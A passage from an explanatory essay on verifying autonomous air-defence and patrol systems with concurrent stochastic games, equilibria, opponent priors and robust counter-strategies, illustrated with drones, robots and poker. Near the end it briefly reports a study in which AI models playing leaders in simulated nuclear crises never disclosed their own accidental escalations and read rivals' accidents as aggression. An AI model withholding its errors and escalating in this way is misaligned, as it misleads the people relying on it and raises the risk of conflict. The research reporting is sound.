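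Suppose, again with invented numbers, that library A detects only an attack that would cause 10 units of damage, and library B detects only one that would cause 5. If the attacker sees which library is running before choosing an attack, the defender does best by always running A, and loses 5 units per round. If the choice is hidden, the defender can do better by running A at random two-thirds of the time and B otherwise. The larger attack then causes ⅓ × 10 units on average and the smaller one ⅔ × 5, which is about 3.3 either way. This is the defender's best policy, and it misses the larger attack less often than the smaller one but still misses it a third of the time.

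Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that neither problem makes much sense if the players take turns, because whoever moves second can counter the other's choice.

Better modelling also made the network game smaller. A 200-round game had 4,781 states in 2018 and 600 in the 2020 study, and the solving time fell from over a minute to under eight seconds. The newer language removed the need for extra states between moves, which the older version of the tool used to combine the players' actions.

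### When the order of moves matters

The effect of simultaneous moves is easier to measure in a third case from the same studies, in which two investors compete in a futures market. Each month the investors decide whether to invest, and the market can bar them, but not in the first month or in two consecutive months. If both investors cash in during the same month, each earns less. The first investor wants the highest expected profit it can guarantee against the market and its rival.

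Over three months, the first investor gets 3.75 in the turn-based model by investing immediately. With simultaneous moves, it gets about 4.33. It now invests in the first month with probability 0.49, and if it waits, it usually invests in the second. The rival can no longer time its own investment to spoil the first investor's profit, because it does not know when the first investor will invest.

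Kwiatkowska and colleagues call the turn-based profits "artificially low" because the market gains an unfair advantage from seeing the investors' choices. For a weapon, a similarly low estimate might be a sensible precaution if the enemy could see the defender's choice.

Simultaneous moves do not always change the result. When the researchers modelled a single investor against the market, hiding the decision brought no extra profit, because the market could already work out when investing was best. Similarly, if optics beat radar against both countermeasures, the gun would always use optics, and a drone that saw this would learn nothing. An engineer can check for this by solving the turn-based game twice, once with each side moving first. If the two values are equal, the defender gains nothing from secrecy and does not need to randomise.

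A turn-based model can also be less cautious than one with simultaneous moves. In another of the team's cases, a customer tries to obtain online services without paying, while three providers share information about who has paid. An earlier turn-based model made the customer finish dealing with one provider before approaching the next. When the researchers let the customer approach all three at once, it obtained more unpaid services, because the providers had no time to warn each other. A model of air defence that makes drones attack one at a time could hide the same weakness. The model can let the drones move after the gun, but it should also let them move together.

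### What limits the size of the model

The largest model in the 2020 study had 3,334,681 states and almost 18 million transitions. The tool solved every model in under two hours on a 2.1 GHz processor with 16 GB of memory.

Those totals somewhat overstate how well the method scales. The largest model describes three users sending data packets over a shared channel, and in most of its states nobody has a real choice, so the matrix has a single entry. Solving that model took a little over an hour. A version of the online-services game had only 715,000 states, but one side had up to 16 actions and the other up to 8. It took nearly two hours to solve, even though it needed only 30 sweeps, compared with 641 for the larger model.

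Most of the tool's running time goes to solving matrices, so the number of actions affects its running time more than the number of players does. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that when players have directly opposed goals and a choice in almost every state, the tool can handle at most hundreds of thousands of states within two hours.

Swarms are a problem because the merged enemy player chooses among combinations of the individual units' actions. Three drones with four countermeasures each give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 columns, and six drones give 4,096. An engineer might reduce the number of columns by treating identical drones as interchangeable, or by removing any countermeasure that is never better for the enemy than another on the list.

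### Hide or run

Both shots in the gun example happen quickly. But in some games a player can improve its chances by waiting, so the guarantee depends on how much time is available. The standard example is a game that de Alfaro and colleagues call *hide-or-run*.

A runner hides behind a small hill and wants to get home. An opponent has one snowball. In each round the runner hides or runs, and the opponent simultaneously waits or throws:

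| | Opponent waits | Opponent throws |
|---|---|---|
| Runner hides | another round | runner is safe |
| Runner runs | runner gets home | snowball hits |

If the opponent throws while the runner is hiding, the snowball is gone and the runner can walk home, which counts as a success here. The runner loses if hit by the snowball or still behind the hill when time runs out.

Let v be the value with one round fewer. If the runner runs with probability p, it succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)v against waiting and 1 − p against throwing. Setting these equal gives p = (1 − v)/(2 − v), so the value with the extra round is 1/(2 − v). The value is 0 with no rounds left, so it is 1/2 with one round, 2/3 with two and k/(k + 1) with k.

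The result can also be explained without algebra. With k rounds, the runner has k + 1 basic plans: run in one of the k rounds, or never run. It picks one at random, each with probability 1/(k + 1). A snowball thrown in a given round hits only if the runner chose that round. If the opponent never throws, the runner fails only if it chose never to run. Either way, it fails with probability at most 1/(k + 1). The opponent can choose when to throw in the same way, and then the runner cannot do better.

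A success probability of 0.9 therefore takes nine rounds, and 0.99 takes 99.

Without a time limit, the runner can make its chance of getting home as close to 1 as it likes by running with a small probability p in every round. Whenever the snowball comes, it hits with probability at most p, and if it never comes, the runner eventually gets home. The runner therefore gets home with probability at least 1 − p. Since p can be as small as the runner wants, the value of the game is 1.

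But no strategy guarantees that the runner gets home with probability exactly 1. If the runner never runs, the opponent waits forever and the runner never gets home. If the runner runs with some positive probability, the opponent can throw in the first round where a run is possible, and has a nonzero chance of hitting. The runner can guarantee a probability of 0.99 or 0.9999, but always has to accept some risk.

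De Alfaro and his co-authors distinguish this from success with probability 1. They describe another game, in which a player throws snowballs at an opponent who must stand behind either the left or the right window. Choosing a window by coin toss gives the thrower a 1/2 chance of a hit each round, so with unlimited snowballs the thrower eventually hits with probability 1. Both games have the value 1, but only the thrower has a strategy that achieves it. Their algorithms distinguish the two cases in time that grows with the square of the game's size. A verifier who computes a value of 1 needs to make this distinction before promising success.

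Value iteration also converges slowly on hide-or-run. After k sweeps, the computed value is k/(k + 1), while the true value is 1. If the program stops when the value changes by less than 0.0001 between sweeps, it stops after 100 sweeps at about 0.990, with an error roughly a hundred times the threshold.

### How patient a strategy may have to be

Researchers measure this kind of waiting by a strategy's *patience*, which is 1 divided by the smallest non-zero probability it gives to any action. The gun's mix of 0.4 and 0.6 has a patience of 2.5. A runner who uses the same p in every round needs a patience of 100 to get home with probability 0.99.

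A patience of 100 is manageable, but linking several such games makes the patience grow extremely fast. Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen proved this in *Winning concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience*, using a game named after Dante's Purgatory. Dante starts on the lowest of seven terraces. Each day Lucifer hides a coin, and Dante guesses whether it shows heads or tails. A correct guess takes him up one terrace, and after the seventh he enters Paradise. He returns to the first terrace if he wrongly guesses heads, and loses forever if he wrongly guesses tails.

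On a single terrace, this is the hide-or-run game, where guessing tails corresponds to running and guessing heads to hiding. Dante can again get as close to certain success as he likes by guessing tails rarely enough. With more terraces, he has to be much more careful on the lower ones, because Lucifer can send him back to the start many times and each return exposes him to the same risk.

Hansen and his co-authors give a strategy that succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε. With n terraces, it guesses tails on the lowest one with probability ε raised to the power 2ⁿ⁻¹. For a success probability of 0.9, this is:

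| Terraces | Probability of guessing tails on the lowest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 |
| 7 | 10⁻⁶⁴ |

The number of decimal places doubles with each terrace, which is what "doubly exponential" means here. The paper also proves that strategies whose probabilities depend only on the current terrace cannot do much better. If Dante uses any strategy, however complicated, that gets him through all seven terraces with probability at least 3/4, Lucifer can keep him there for around 10²⁵ years at one guess a day, or about 100 billion years at one guess per nanosecond.

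*Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (2015) shows that the player trying to prevent the outcome can need the same degree of patience. This matters to a defender who wants to keep a drone out indefinitely. The paper also shows that the necessary patience can grow exponentially with the number of actions, even if play can continue from just one state.

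These are deliberately constructed worst cases, and there is no evidence that typical weapon models behave like Purgatory. But a verifier should check the smallest probabilities in any strategy the tool produces. A program that uses a single 64-bit random number to choose an action cannot represent a probability below about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, so it would round 10⁻⁶⁴ to zero. Dante would then never guess tails on the lowest terrace, and Lucifer could keep him there by always showing tails. Range testing also could not confirm that a weapon takes an action once in 10⁶⁴ rounds.

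For a short engagement, the value without a time limit may be almost meaningless. If Dante has only seven days, he has to guess correctly every time, and the highest probability he can guarantee is 1/128, or less than 1%. The engineer should put the deadline into the property, for example ⟨⟨runner⟩⟩ Pmax=? [ F≤9 home ] instead of ⟨⟨runner⟩⟩ Pmax=? [ F home ]. This also limits the calculation to nine sweeps and makes it exact apart from rounding.

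Setting the deadline requires some knowledge of the enemy. In a military version of the game, the runner is a missile launcher that has to leave cover, and the snowball is the only munition on a drone circling overhead. If the launcher has three rounds in which to move and the drone can stay for all of them, the guarantee is 0.75. If the drone has to turn back after two, the launcher can wait and move in the third, and the guarantee is 1. How long the drone can stay depends on its fuel or battery, which the enemy has good reason to keep secret.

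## Enemies with aims of their own

So far the modelled enemy has had one aim, to make the defence fail. Real opponents also want to keep their drones, save ammunition or avoid starting a war. Instead of assuming the worst case, a verifier can give the enemy its own *payoffs*, numbers that measure how much it values each outcome, and assume that it pursues them. The result is then an equilibrium, which is weaker than a worst-case guarantee because it depends on that assumption.

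### What counts as an equilibrium

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, one for each player, such that neither player can do better by changing its own strategy while the other's stays the same. Write u₁ and u₂ for the expected payoffs of the defender and the enemy. The pair (σ\*, τ\*) is an equilibrium if

- u₁(σ\*, τ\*) ≥ u₁(σ, τ\*) for every defender strategy σ
- u₂(σ\*, τ\*) ≥ u₂(σ\*, τ) for every enemy strategy τ.

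The first line compares the defender's options against τ\* only. It does not determine what the defender gets if the enemy plays a different strategy, whereas a guarantee covers every τ. In a zero-sum game, however, each player's equilibrium strategy also guarantees the value of the game.

Many games have several equilibria. PRISM-games normally picks a *social-welfare equilibrium*, one with the highest sum of payoffs, and requires that neither player could gain by deviating in any state of the model. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, if several equilibria tie for the highest sum, the tool picks the one best for player 1.

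In a *correlated equilibrium*, each player gets an instruction from a shared random signal, such as a traffic light, and no player gains by disobeying while the others obey. *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) describes three cars at a junction, where cars 1 and 3 can cross together but car 2 would hit either of them. A car scores 5 for crossing safely and −5 for giving way. If a fair coin decides whether car 2 or the other two cars go, each car averages 0. Without a shared signal, the Nash equilibrium with the most equal payoffs has the cars giving way nearly all the time, and each scores between −9 and −10.

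### Two robots crossing a grid

The 2020 study of simultaneous games by Kwiatkowska and colleagues uses two robots to show how much two sides can gain. The robots start in opposite corners of a square grid, and each tries to reach the other's starting corner. They move at the same time, always towards their goals. With probability 0.25, obstacles push a robot in a neighbouring direction, for example north instead of north-west. The robots crash if they enter the same cell.

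For the worst case, the researchers asked how likely the first robot is to arrive without crashing if the second tries to prevent it. They then gave both robots the aim of arriving safely:

⟨⟨robot1 : robot2⟩⟩ max=? ( P[ ¬crash U goal1 ] + P[ ¬crash U goal2 ] )

The colon separates the two sides, and U means "until", so each robot has to avoid a crash until it reaches its goal.

| Grid | First robot, against a hostile second robot | Each robot, at equilibrium |
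|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 0.912 | 1 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.939 | 1 |
| 20 × 20 | 0.958 | 1 |

With no deadline, the two robots can always avoid each other and reach their goals. But on the smallest of these grids, no strategy guarantees the first robot more than a 0.912 probability of reaching its goal. The remaining 0.088 comes entirely from assuming that the second robot is also trying to reach its own.

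Deadlines make cooperation harder. If there is time only for the direct diagonal, both robots take it, and on grids with an odd number of cells per side they often collide. With slightly more time on such grids, in equilibrium one robot takes the diagonal and the other takes a detour, so their chances of success are unequal. The equilibrium conditions do not determine which robot should take the detour, because the robots could just as well swap roles.

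*Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2018) compared equilibrium play with zero-sum play in several such cases. At least one side always gained from equilibrium play, and in all but one case neither side lost.

### Why equilibria cost more to compute

When the players have separate aims, each state has two payoff tables, one for each player, so solving a single linear program per state is no longer enough. The tool finds every equilibrium for the two tables and selects the one with the highest sum of the players' payoffs.

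To do this, it has to consider which actions each player might use with positive probability. A player with n actions has 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets of actions, so two players have (2ⁿ − 1)² combinations. That is 9 combinations if each player has two actions, and more than four billion if each has 16. One test game in the 2020 study had 12 actions per player and 523,251 equilibria, and took an hour and three-quarters to solve.

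On a 24 × 24 robot grid with a limit of 24 moves, the tool took just under four minutes to solve the worst-case problem and 29 minutes to solve the equilibrium problem. For models with choices in almost every state, the largest model it can solve in two hours falls from hundreds of thousands of states to tens of thousands.

Correlated equilibria are much easier to compute. The unknowns are the probabilities p(a, b) that the signal recommends action a to the defender and b to the enemy. For every pair of defender actions a and a′, the program requires

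Σ p(a, b) [u₁(a, b) − u₁(a′, b)] ≥ 0, summed over all enemy actions b,

so a defender told to play a cannot gain by switching to a′. The enemy has matching constraints. All of them are linear, so a single linear program finds the correlated equilibrium with the highest sum. For one test game with three players and four actions each, Kwiatkowska and colleagues report 0.08 seconds, compared with almost ten minutes for the best Nash equilibrium.

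Stopping early is also riskier, because equilibrium values can rise and fall between sweeps, so an unfinished calculation may overstate what the defender gets.

### Two patrols at a border

Each robot's goal was to arrive. To test the idea on an enemy, suppose two automated patrols from rival states meet at a disputed border. Each either holds its fire or fires first, without seeing the other's choice. In this invented example, each cell gives the defender's payoff first and the enemy's second.

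| | Enemy holds | Enemy fires |
|---|---|---|
| Defender holds | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Defender fires | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both sides hold, neither gains by firing alone, which would lower its payoff from 3 to 2. If both fire, neither gains by holding alone, which would lower its payoff from 1 to 0. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each side holds half the time and averages 1.5. PRISM-games would select the equilibrium in which both hold and return the sum of the payoffs, 6, with 3 for each side.

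The defender can guarantee itself a payoff of only 1. If it holds with probability x and the enemy fires, it gets 1 − x on average, which is highest when it never holds. A defender that mistakes the 3 for a guarantee and programs its patrol to hold gets 0 if the enemy fires.

If the patrol holds, the enemy gets 3 by holding too and 2 by firing. But an enemy that expects the defender to fire will also fire, even without spite, because it then gets 1 instead of 0. Fear of being fired on can therefore cause a fight that neither side wants, and a defender who always fires to secure its guarantee gives the enemy good reason for that fear. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar game between human authorities and an advanced AI system as an assurance game or security dilemma.

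If the enemy holds with probability p, the defender expects 3p from holding and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from firing. Holding is better when p is above one half, but the equilibrium calculation does not give the value of p.

### What the defender has to know about the enemy

The figure of 3 is right only if the payoffs are correct, the enemy acts rationally on them, and both sides expect the same equilibrium. The guarantee of 1 depends on none of these assumptions, because it uses only the defender's own payoffs.

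The enemy's payoffs are hard to establish, and small errors in them can change the result greatly. Suppose the enemy's leaders would welcome a quick victory, so that firing on a holding patrol is worth 4 to them instead of 2. The enemy then does better by firing, whatever the defender does, and the defender's best reply is to fire too. This is the only equilibrium, and the tool returns 2 instead of 6. The defender's guarantee is still 1.

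The three-car example is just as sensitive. Car 2 gives way in the original social-welfare Nash equilibrium, but when Kwiatkowska and colleagues made its driver reckless by changing one of the 24 payoffs, the other two cars gave way instead. In *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025), two simulated vehicles head for the same lane, but each misjudges the other's target, so they plan from different games and behave unsafely. A military analyst can try to infer the enemy's payoffs from its past conduct, but an enemy who knows this can act to mislead the analyst.

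The assumption of rationality is easier to defend for written policy, since a government has months to work out which rules serve it best. It is less certain for the software that makes the decision at the border. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) asks AI models whether a state should limit autonomous weapons or accelerate their deployment. The scenario is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to accelerate. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, as an equilibrium calculation would have predicted, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit.

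Even rational players who know each other's payoffs can expect different equilibria. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) shows this in a simulated chase. The pursuer computes an equilibrium in which the evader turns right at the boundary, while the evader computes one in which it turns left. When *ALGAMES* (2021) started simulated cars with mismatched expectations, repeated planning soon removed most of the mismatches, though some persisted. Two patrols that may fire within a second of meeting have little time to correct a mismatch this way.

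Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search*, make robots agree by having them all choose the equilibrium that scores best on a common objective. They acknowledge that a robot that does badly under that objective may defect. On roads, an outside authority could set the objective, and for competitive settings they suggest a mediator who privately recommends actions, as in a correlated equilibrium. Rival armed forces would need a mediator they both trusted and a channel on which neither could jam or forge messages.

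I think agreement is the weakest of these assumptions when the enemy is secret, because secrecy rules out most ways of reaching it. A verifier can still report the equilibrium value, but should report it separately from the guarantee and list the enemy payoffs used to compute it.

### Rules for avoiding an accidental clash

Equilibria are more useful when both sides want to avoid an accident and are willing to discuss rules. They then need to know which rules would be stable if both adopted them, which worst-case analysis cannot determine. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) describes two aircraft with neural networks that advise the pilots how to avoid a collision. With equilibrium strategies, the aircraft could reach a safe separation sooner than a zero-sum analysis suggested.

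Any rule for the patrols has to allow for misfires. Suppose each patrol that intends to hold fire has a 1% chance of shooting by accident at each meeting. If both sides respond to any shot by firing at every later meeting, the chance of getting through 50 meetings without a shot is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If they respond by firing only at the next meeting and then go back to holding fire, both sides intend to hold fire at the start of about 98% of meetings in the long run.

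The second rule can also restrain the enemy that values firing on a holding patrol at 4. If misfires are ignored, this enemy gains 1 by breaking the rule but loses 2 at the next meeting, where it gets 1 instead of 3. It therefore does better by keeping the rule if the chance of another meeting is above one half. The rule works for a range of enemy payoffs, so neither side needs to know the other's payoffs exactly.

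PRISM-games would not generate this rule for such an enemy. It works backwards from a last meeting, in which the enemy fires because it cannot be punished later. But an engineer can write the rule into the model, fix one side's behaviour and solve the resulting MDP for the other side, which shows whether that side would gain by breaking the rule.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), AI models played leaders in simulated nuclear crises, and 18 of 21 games included at least one accidental escalation. The models were privately told about their own accidents and prompted to consider telling their opponent. None explicitly did so, and they treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression. A rule requiring a message after every misfire might help if the other side has reason to believe it.

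Recent robotics research is also moving towards encounters of this kind. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) shows how two vehicles in a tight space can settle on one equilibrium. *A Game-Theoretic MPC Planner for Cooperative and Adversarial Drone Coordination* (2026) presents a flight planner for drones with shared or opposing aims, which finds candidate solutions without proving that they are equilibria. The planner by Engle and colleagues does prove that its solutions are equilibria, but its model has no chance events, so it could not represent a misfire.

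The machines also have to follow the stable rule in practice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that agreements need trust and transparency, and that no current method can verify whether an advanced AI model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Simple patrol software would be easier to check, but each state would have to let the other inspect it.

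## Putting probabilities on the enemy's conduct

An equilibrium calculation derives the enemy's conduct from its payoffs. Analysts who do not know the payoffs can instead put a prior on the conduct itself. The defender then looks for a *best response*, the strategy with the highest expected result against that prior. However, a best response can do very badly against an enemy the prior does not describe. *Exploitability* measures this danger as the amount by which a strategy's worst result falls below the value of the game.

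### Two readings of 80% jamming

The estimate that the enemy jams four times in five can mean that each drone chooses afresh for every shot, or that four drones in five always jam while the fifth always uses smoke. The second reading makes it a prior over *types*, kinds of enemy that each behave in their own way. As with the broken smoke dispensers, the difference matters once there is more than one shot. If each drone chooses afresh, optics twice succeeds with probability 1 − 0.28² = 0.92. If the types are fixed, the probability is

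0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.896.

The second figure is lower because a miss is bad news about the drone. Optics misses a jamming drone with probability 0.2 and a smoke drone with probability 0.6, so after one miss the probability that the drone is a jammer drops from 0.8 to

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.57.

This is Bayesian updating, and the revised probability is called the *posterior*. Radar is better only when the probability of jamming is below 0.5, so a gun that observes only hits and misses should stay with optics. Choosing optics twice is therefore the best response to the prior over types.

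If every drone uses smoke, the result falls from the 0.896 expected under the prior to 0.64. The randomised defence, which chooses radar 40% of the time, yields 0.84 against both kinds of drone. Compared with that defence, relying on the prior gains 0.056 if the prior is right and loses 0.20 if every drone uses smoke.

All this assumes that the drone cannot read the gun's mode in time. If it can, the value of the two-shot game is only 0.64. The defender can achieve that by using optics for both shots, so acting on this prior does no harm. A prior does harm only when it leads the defender to depart from the strategy that is best in the worst case.

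### Learning from one drone to the next

A base that faces many drones can revise its prior after each attack, usually by counting. Suppose the analysts start with four imaginary jamming drones and one imaginary smoke drone, and add each real attack to the right count. Their first estimate of jamming is 80%. After four smoke attacks in a row, it falls to 4 in 9, which is below one half, and the best response switches to radar. If they had started with 40 and 10, the first estimate would also have been 80%, but the switch would have taken 31 smoke attacks in a row. Readers of the estimate therefore also need the starting counts, which determine how quickly new attacks change it.

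*Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) sets out the general procedure. The player starts with a prior over the opponent's strategies, observes some play, computes the posterior and responds to its mean. The mean is enough because the expected payoff against a distribution over strategies equals the payoff against the mean strategy.

In large games the full posterior is hard to compute, so programs often consider only a few candidate strategies. Ganzfried shows that such a program can end up assigning nearly all the probability to a wrong one. In his example, an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, and the program's three candidates average to exactly that strategy. Yet as evidence accumulates, the program settles on one candidate, which plays rock only a fifth of the time.

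The same could happen to the gun. Suppose the analysts allow for two types of enemy, one that jams 90% of the time and one that jams 20%, but the real enemy jams half the time. A typical pair of attacks contains one of each countermeasure. The first type produces that pair in a given order with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so each such pair is evidence for the second type. Eventually the gun always uses radar, and its calculated probability of success is 0.78. The actual probability is 0.6, and an enemy that noticed could lower it to 0.3 by always jamming.

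Ganzfried's own algorithm avoids this problem by searching over all strategies instead of only those on a short list. Under standard statistical conditions, it converges on the opponent's true strategy, provided that strategy never changes.

### Trusting the prior only partly

A natural response to these dangers is to trust the prior with some probability p and prepare for the worst otherwise. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling developed this idea for poker in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007). Their example is a player who has studied an old version of a rival program and expects the new version to play 75% of hands the same way, but thinks it could play the other 25% in any way.

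Formally, the enemy follows the prior with probability p, and otherwise plays its best reply to the defender's strategy. The defender chooses the strategy σ that maximises

p × u(σ, prior) + (1 − p) × min over τ of u(σ, τ),

where u is the probability of success and τ ranges over all enemy strategies. The solution is a *restricted Nash response*. With p = 0 it is the worst-case strategy and with p = 1 it is the best response to the prior.

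Let x be the probability that the gun uses radar for one shot. If the enemy follows the prior, the gun succeeds with probability 0.72 − 0.3x. For any x up to 0.4, the enemy's best reply is smoke, so the gun's worst-case probability of success is 0.4 + 0.5x. In that range, raising x by 0.1 lowers the probability of success by 0.03 if the enemy follows the prior and raises it by 0.05 if the enemy uses smoke. If p is the probability that the enemy follows the prior, the two effects balance when 0.03p = 0.05(1 − p), at p = 0.625.

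Below that point the best strategy is the mix of 40% radar and 60% optics, and above it, pure optics. The switch is sudden, so raising p from 0.62 to 0.63 lowers the gun's guarantee from 0.6 to 0.4.

At p = 0.9 the formula gives

0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.688.

The guarantee is 0.4, because the enemy might not follow the prior nine times in ten. The figure of 0.688 assumes that it does, and fixing part of the enemy's behaviour in this way can never lower the computed value. It would therefore be wrong to describe 0.688 as a guarantee that allows for a 10% chance of error in the prior.

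Statisticians call this construction the *ε-contamination model*, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964 to protect estimates against bad data. It replaces a single distribution with the set of all mixtures that draw from that distribution with probability 1 − ε and from any other distribution with probability ε. Here ε is 1 − p. In the one-shot game with p = 0.9, the enemy's overall rate of jamming ranges from 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to 0.82. At 0.72, optics succeeds with probability 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.72, which is again 0.688. So even with a 10% doubt about the prior, the model rules out every enemy that jams less than 72% of the time.

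A model of a restricted Nash response starts with a chance event that decides whether the enemy follows the prior, and the defender must not see the result. But standard model checkers such as PRISM-games let players see the whole state. The modelled defender would therefore use optics against an enemy that follows the prior and the random mix against any other, and the tool would report 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.708. A real defender could not achieve this, because it would not know which enemy it faces. For a single shot, an engineer can avoid the problem by letting chance override the enemy's action after both sides have chosen.

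A simple bound links what the defender gains from a restricted Nash response to what it risks. Let v be the value of the game, G the strategy's gain over v when the enemy follows the prior, and E its exploitability. The defender could always have had at least v by ignoring the prior, so

p(v + G) + (1 − p)(v − E) ≥ v, and therefore E ≤ G × p / (1 − p).

*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) proves a version of this for programs that look only a few moves ahead. At p = 0.5 the exploitability cannot exceed the gain. At p = 0.9 it can be up to nine times the gain. In the gun example, that allows an exploitability of 1.08, so the bound rules out nothing.

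### Setting a floor instead

Officials can usually say what result they would refuse to accept, even though they may find it hard to say how far they trust a prior. In 1952 Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed a rule for statistical decisions that uses such a limit. The decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable result for the worst case, then chooses, from the strategies that meet it, the one with the best expected result under the prior.

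A floor of 0.55 requires 0.4 + 0.5x ≥ 0.55, where x is the probability that the gun uses radar, so x must be at least 0.3. Using radar more often lowers the probability of success under the prior, so the gun uses it exactly 30% of the time. If the prior is right, the gun succeeds with probability 0.72 − 0.09 = 0.63.

| Share of radar | Result under the prior | Guarantee | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
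| 40% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0% | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

With the floor, the verifier can also claim that the 0.55 holds for every enemy in the model, even if the prior is wrong. The 0.688 in the previous calculation depended on the prior being right nine times in ten.

Johanson and colleagues prove that every restricted Nash response is also the best strategy for some floor. If another strategy had at least as good a guarantee and did better under the prior, it would have a higher weighted sum, which is impossible because the restricted Nash response maximizes that sum.

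Choosing a floor first and then finding a matching p is harder. In the one-shot game, the three middle rows of the table are solutions only at exactly p = 0.625, so an engineer who tried p = 0.1, 0.2 and so on would never find them. For a small matrix, the engineer can impose the floor directly by giving a linear program one constraint for each enemy action. This was not feasible for large games in 2007, so Johanson and his colleagues varied p instead.

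When several strategies achieve the value of a game, the defender can choose whichever does best under a prior and keep the full guarantee. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) illustrates this with noughts and crosses. Opening in the centre and opening in a corner both lead to a draw against perfect play, so a player who knows that the opponent answers corner openings badly can open there without giving up the guaranteed draw. The gun cannot use a prior this way, because the 40% mix is the only strategy that guarantees 0.6.

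### What the poker experiments found

Johanson and colleagues tested best responses on two-player limit Texas hold'em, using seven existing poker programs as opponents. For each one, they typically watched it play 5 million hands, counted how often it took each action in a simplified version of the game, and computed the best response to those frequencies. They then played every response against all seven programs and against an eighth that was close to equilibrium.

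They measured winnings in *millibets* (thousandths of the standard bet) per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 millibets per hand. They also computed a restricted Nash response to each program, choosing p so that the response's exploitability was close to 100 millibets per hand.

| Program modelled | Best response: against that program | Best response: average over all eight | Restricted response: against that program | Restricted response: average over all eight |
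|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |
| S2298 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 |

The best responses beat the programs they were built for but did poorly against the others. The response to A60 won 2170 millibets a hand from A60 but lost 701 a hand to A80, almost as much as it would have lost by folding every hand. A60 was a weak program, yet it beat every best response built for another opponent.

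A best response won much less when its model of the opponent was even slightly wrong. S1239 and S1399 came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. Against S1239, the best response to S1399 won 75, while the best response to S1239 itself won 106, a drop of 31, or about 30%. The corresponding drop for the restricted responses was 6.

How much the restricted responses gave up for safety depended on the opponent. They kept more than 60% of the best response's winnings against five of the seven programs, and nearly all of them against the three S programs, but little more than a quarter against A60 and A80. Their exploitability was about 100, whereas charts for two of the programs show a full best response's exploitability reaching several thousand. The most a restricted response lost in the tournament was 45.

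The near-equilibrium program, which used no information about its opponents, averaged 56. Only four of the seven restricted responses did better. A player who had modelled the wrong opponent could therefore expect little benefit or harm from the model.

The team also built two adaptive players that each chose among four ready-made responses according to how well each response was doing. Against two programs from outside the training set, the player with restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium program did, while the player with best responses performed poorly. An air-defence crew faces the same problem when the enemy fields a drone that nobody has modelled.

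Tossing a coin between the best response and the worst-case strategy is less effective than using a restricted response. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, compared the two in a small poker game, with the same opponent model given a weight of one half in each. Their winnings were similar, but the coin toss had an exploitability of 2.04 chips a hand and the restricted response only about 0.15. The restricted response can drop moves that risk a lot for a small gain, while the coin toss still plays the reckless best response half the time.

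### When some of the prior rests on no data

The 2007 experiments used millions of observed poker hands, and nobody will observe an enemy weapon that often. A follow-up paper, *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009), identifies three weaknesses in restricted Nash responses when data are scarce or unsuitable.

They modelled a program called Orange, which played too aggressively and was exploitable for 28 millibets a game. As p rose, the responses did better against the model of Orange but eventually worse against Orange itself. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the responses easier to exploit and less profitable. A model built from a million games of Orange against itself was useless, because Orange avoided situations that a different opponent would force on it. Where the model had no observations, it defaulted to predicting that Orange would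 call, which was often wrong.

Their remedy was to set the level of trust separately for each decision. If analysts have seen the opponent at a decision point n times, the opponent is assumed to follow the model there with a probability that grows with n, for example n/(n + 1). At a point where they have never seen it, the opponent is assumed to be free to choose whatever hurts the player most. They call the result a *data-biased response*. With most of the rules they tried for setting trust, the responses no longer overfitted. With a hundred observed games, the responses won almost nothing extra, but they did little harm unless trust was set close to its maximum.

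The formula n/(n + 1) also has a Bayesian interpretation. It produces the strategy with the best worst case over a family of priors, each carrying no more weight than a single observation, so the analyst doesn't have to pick one prior.

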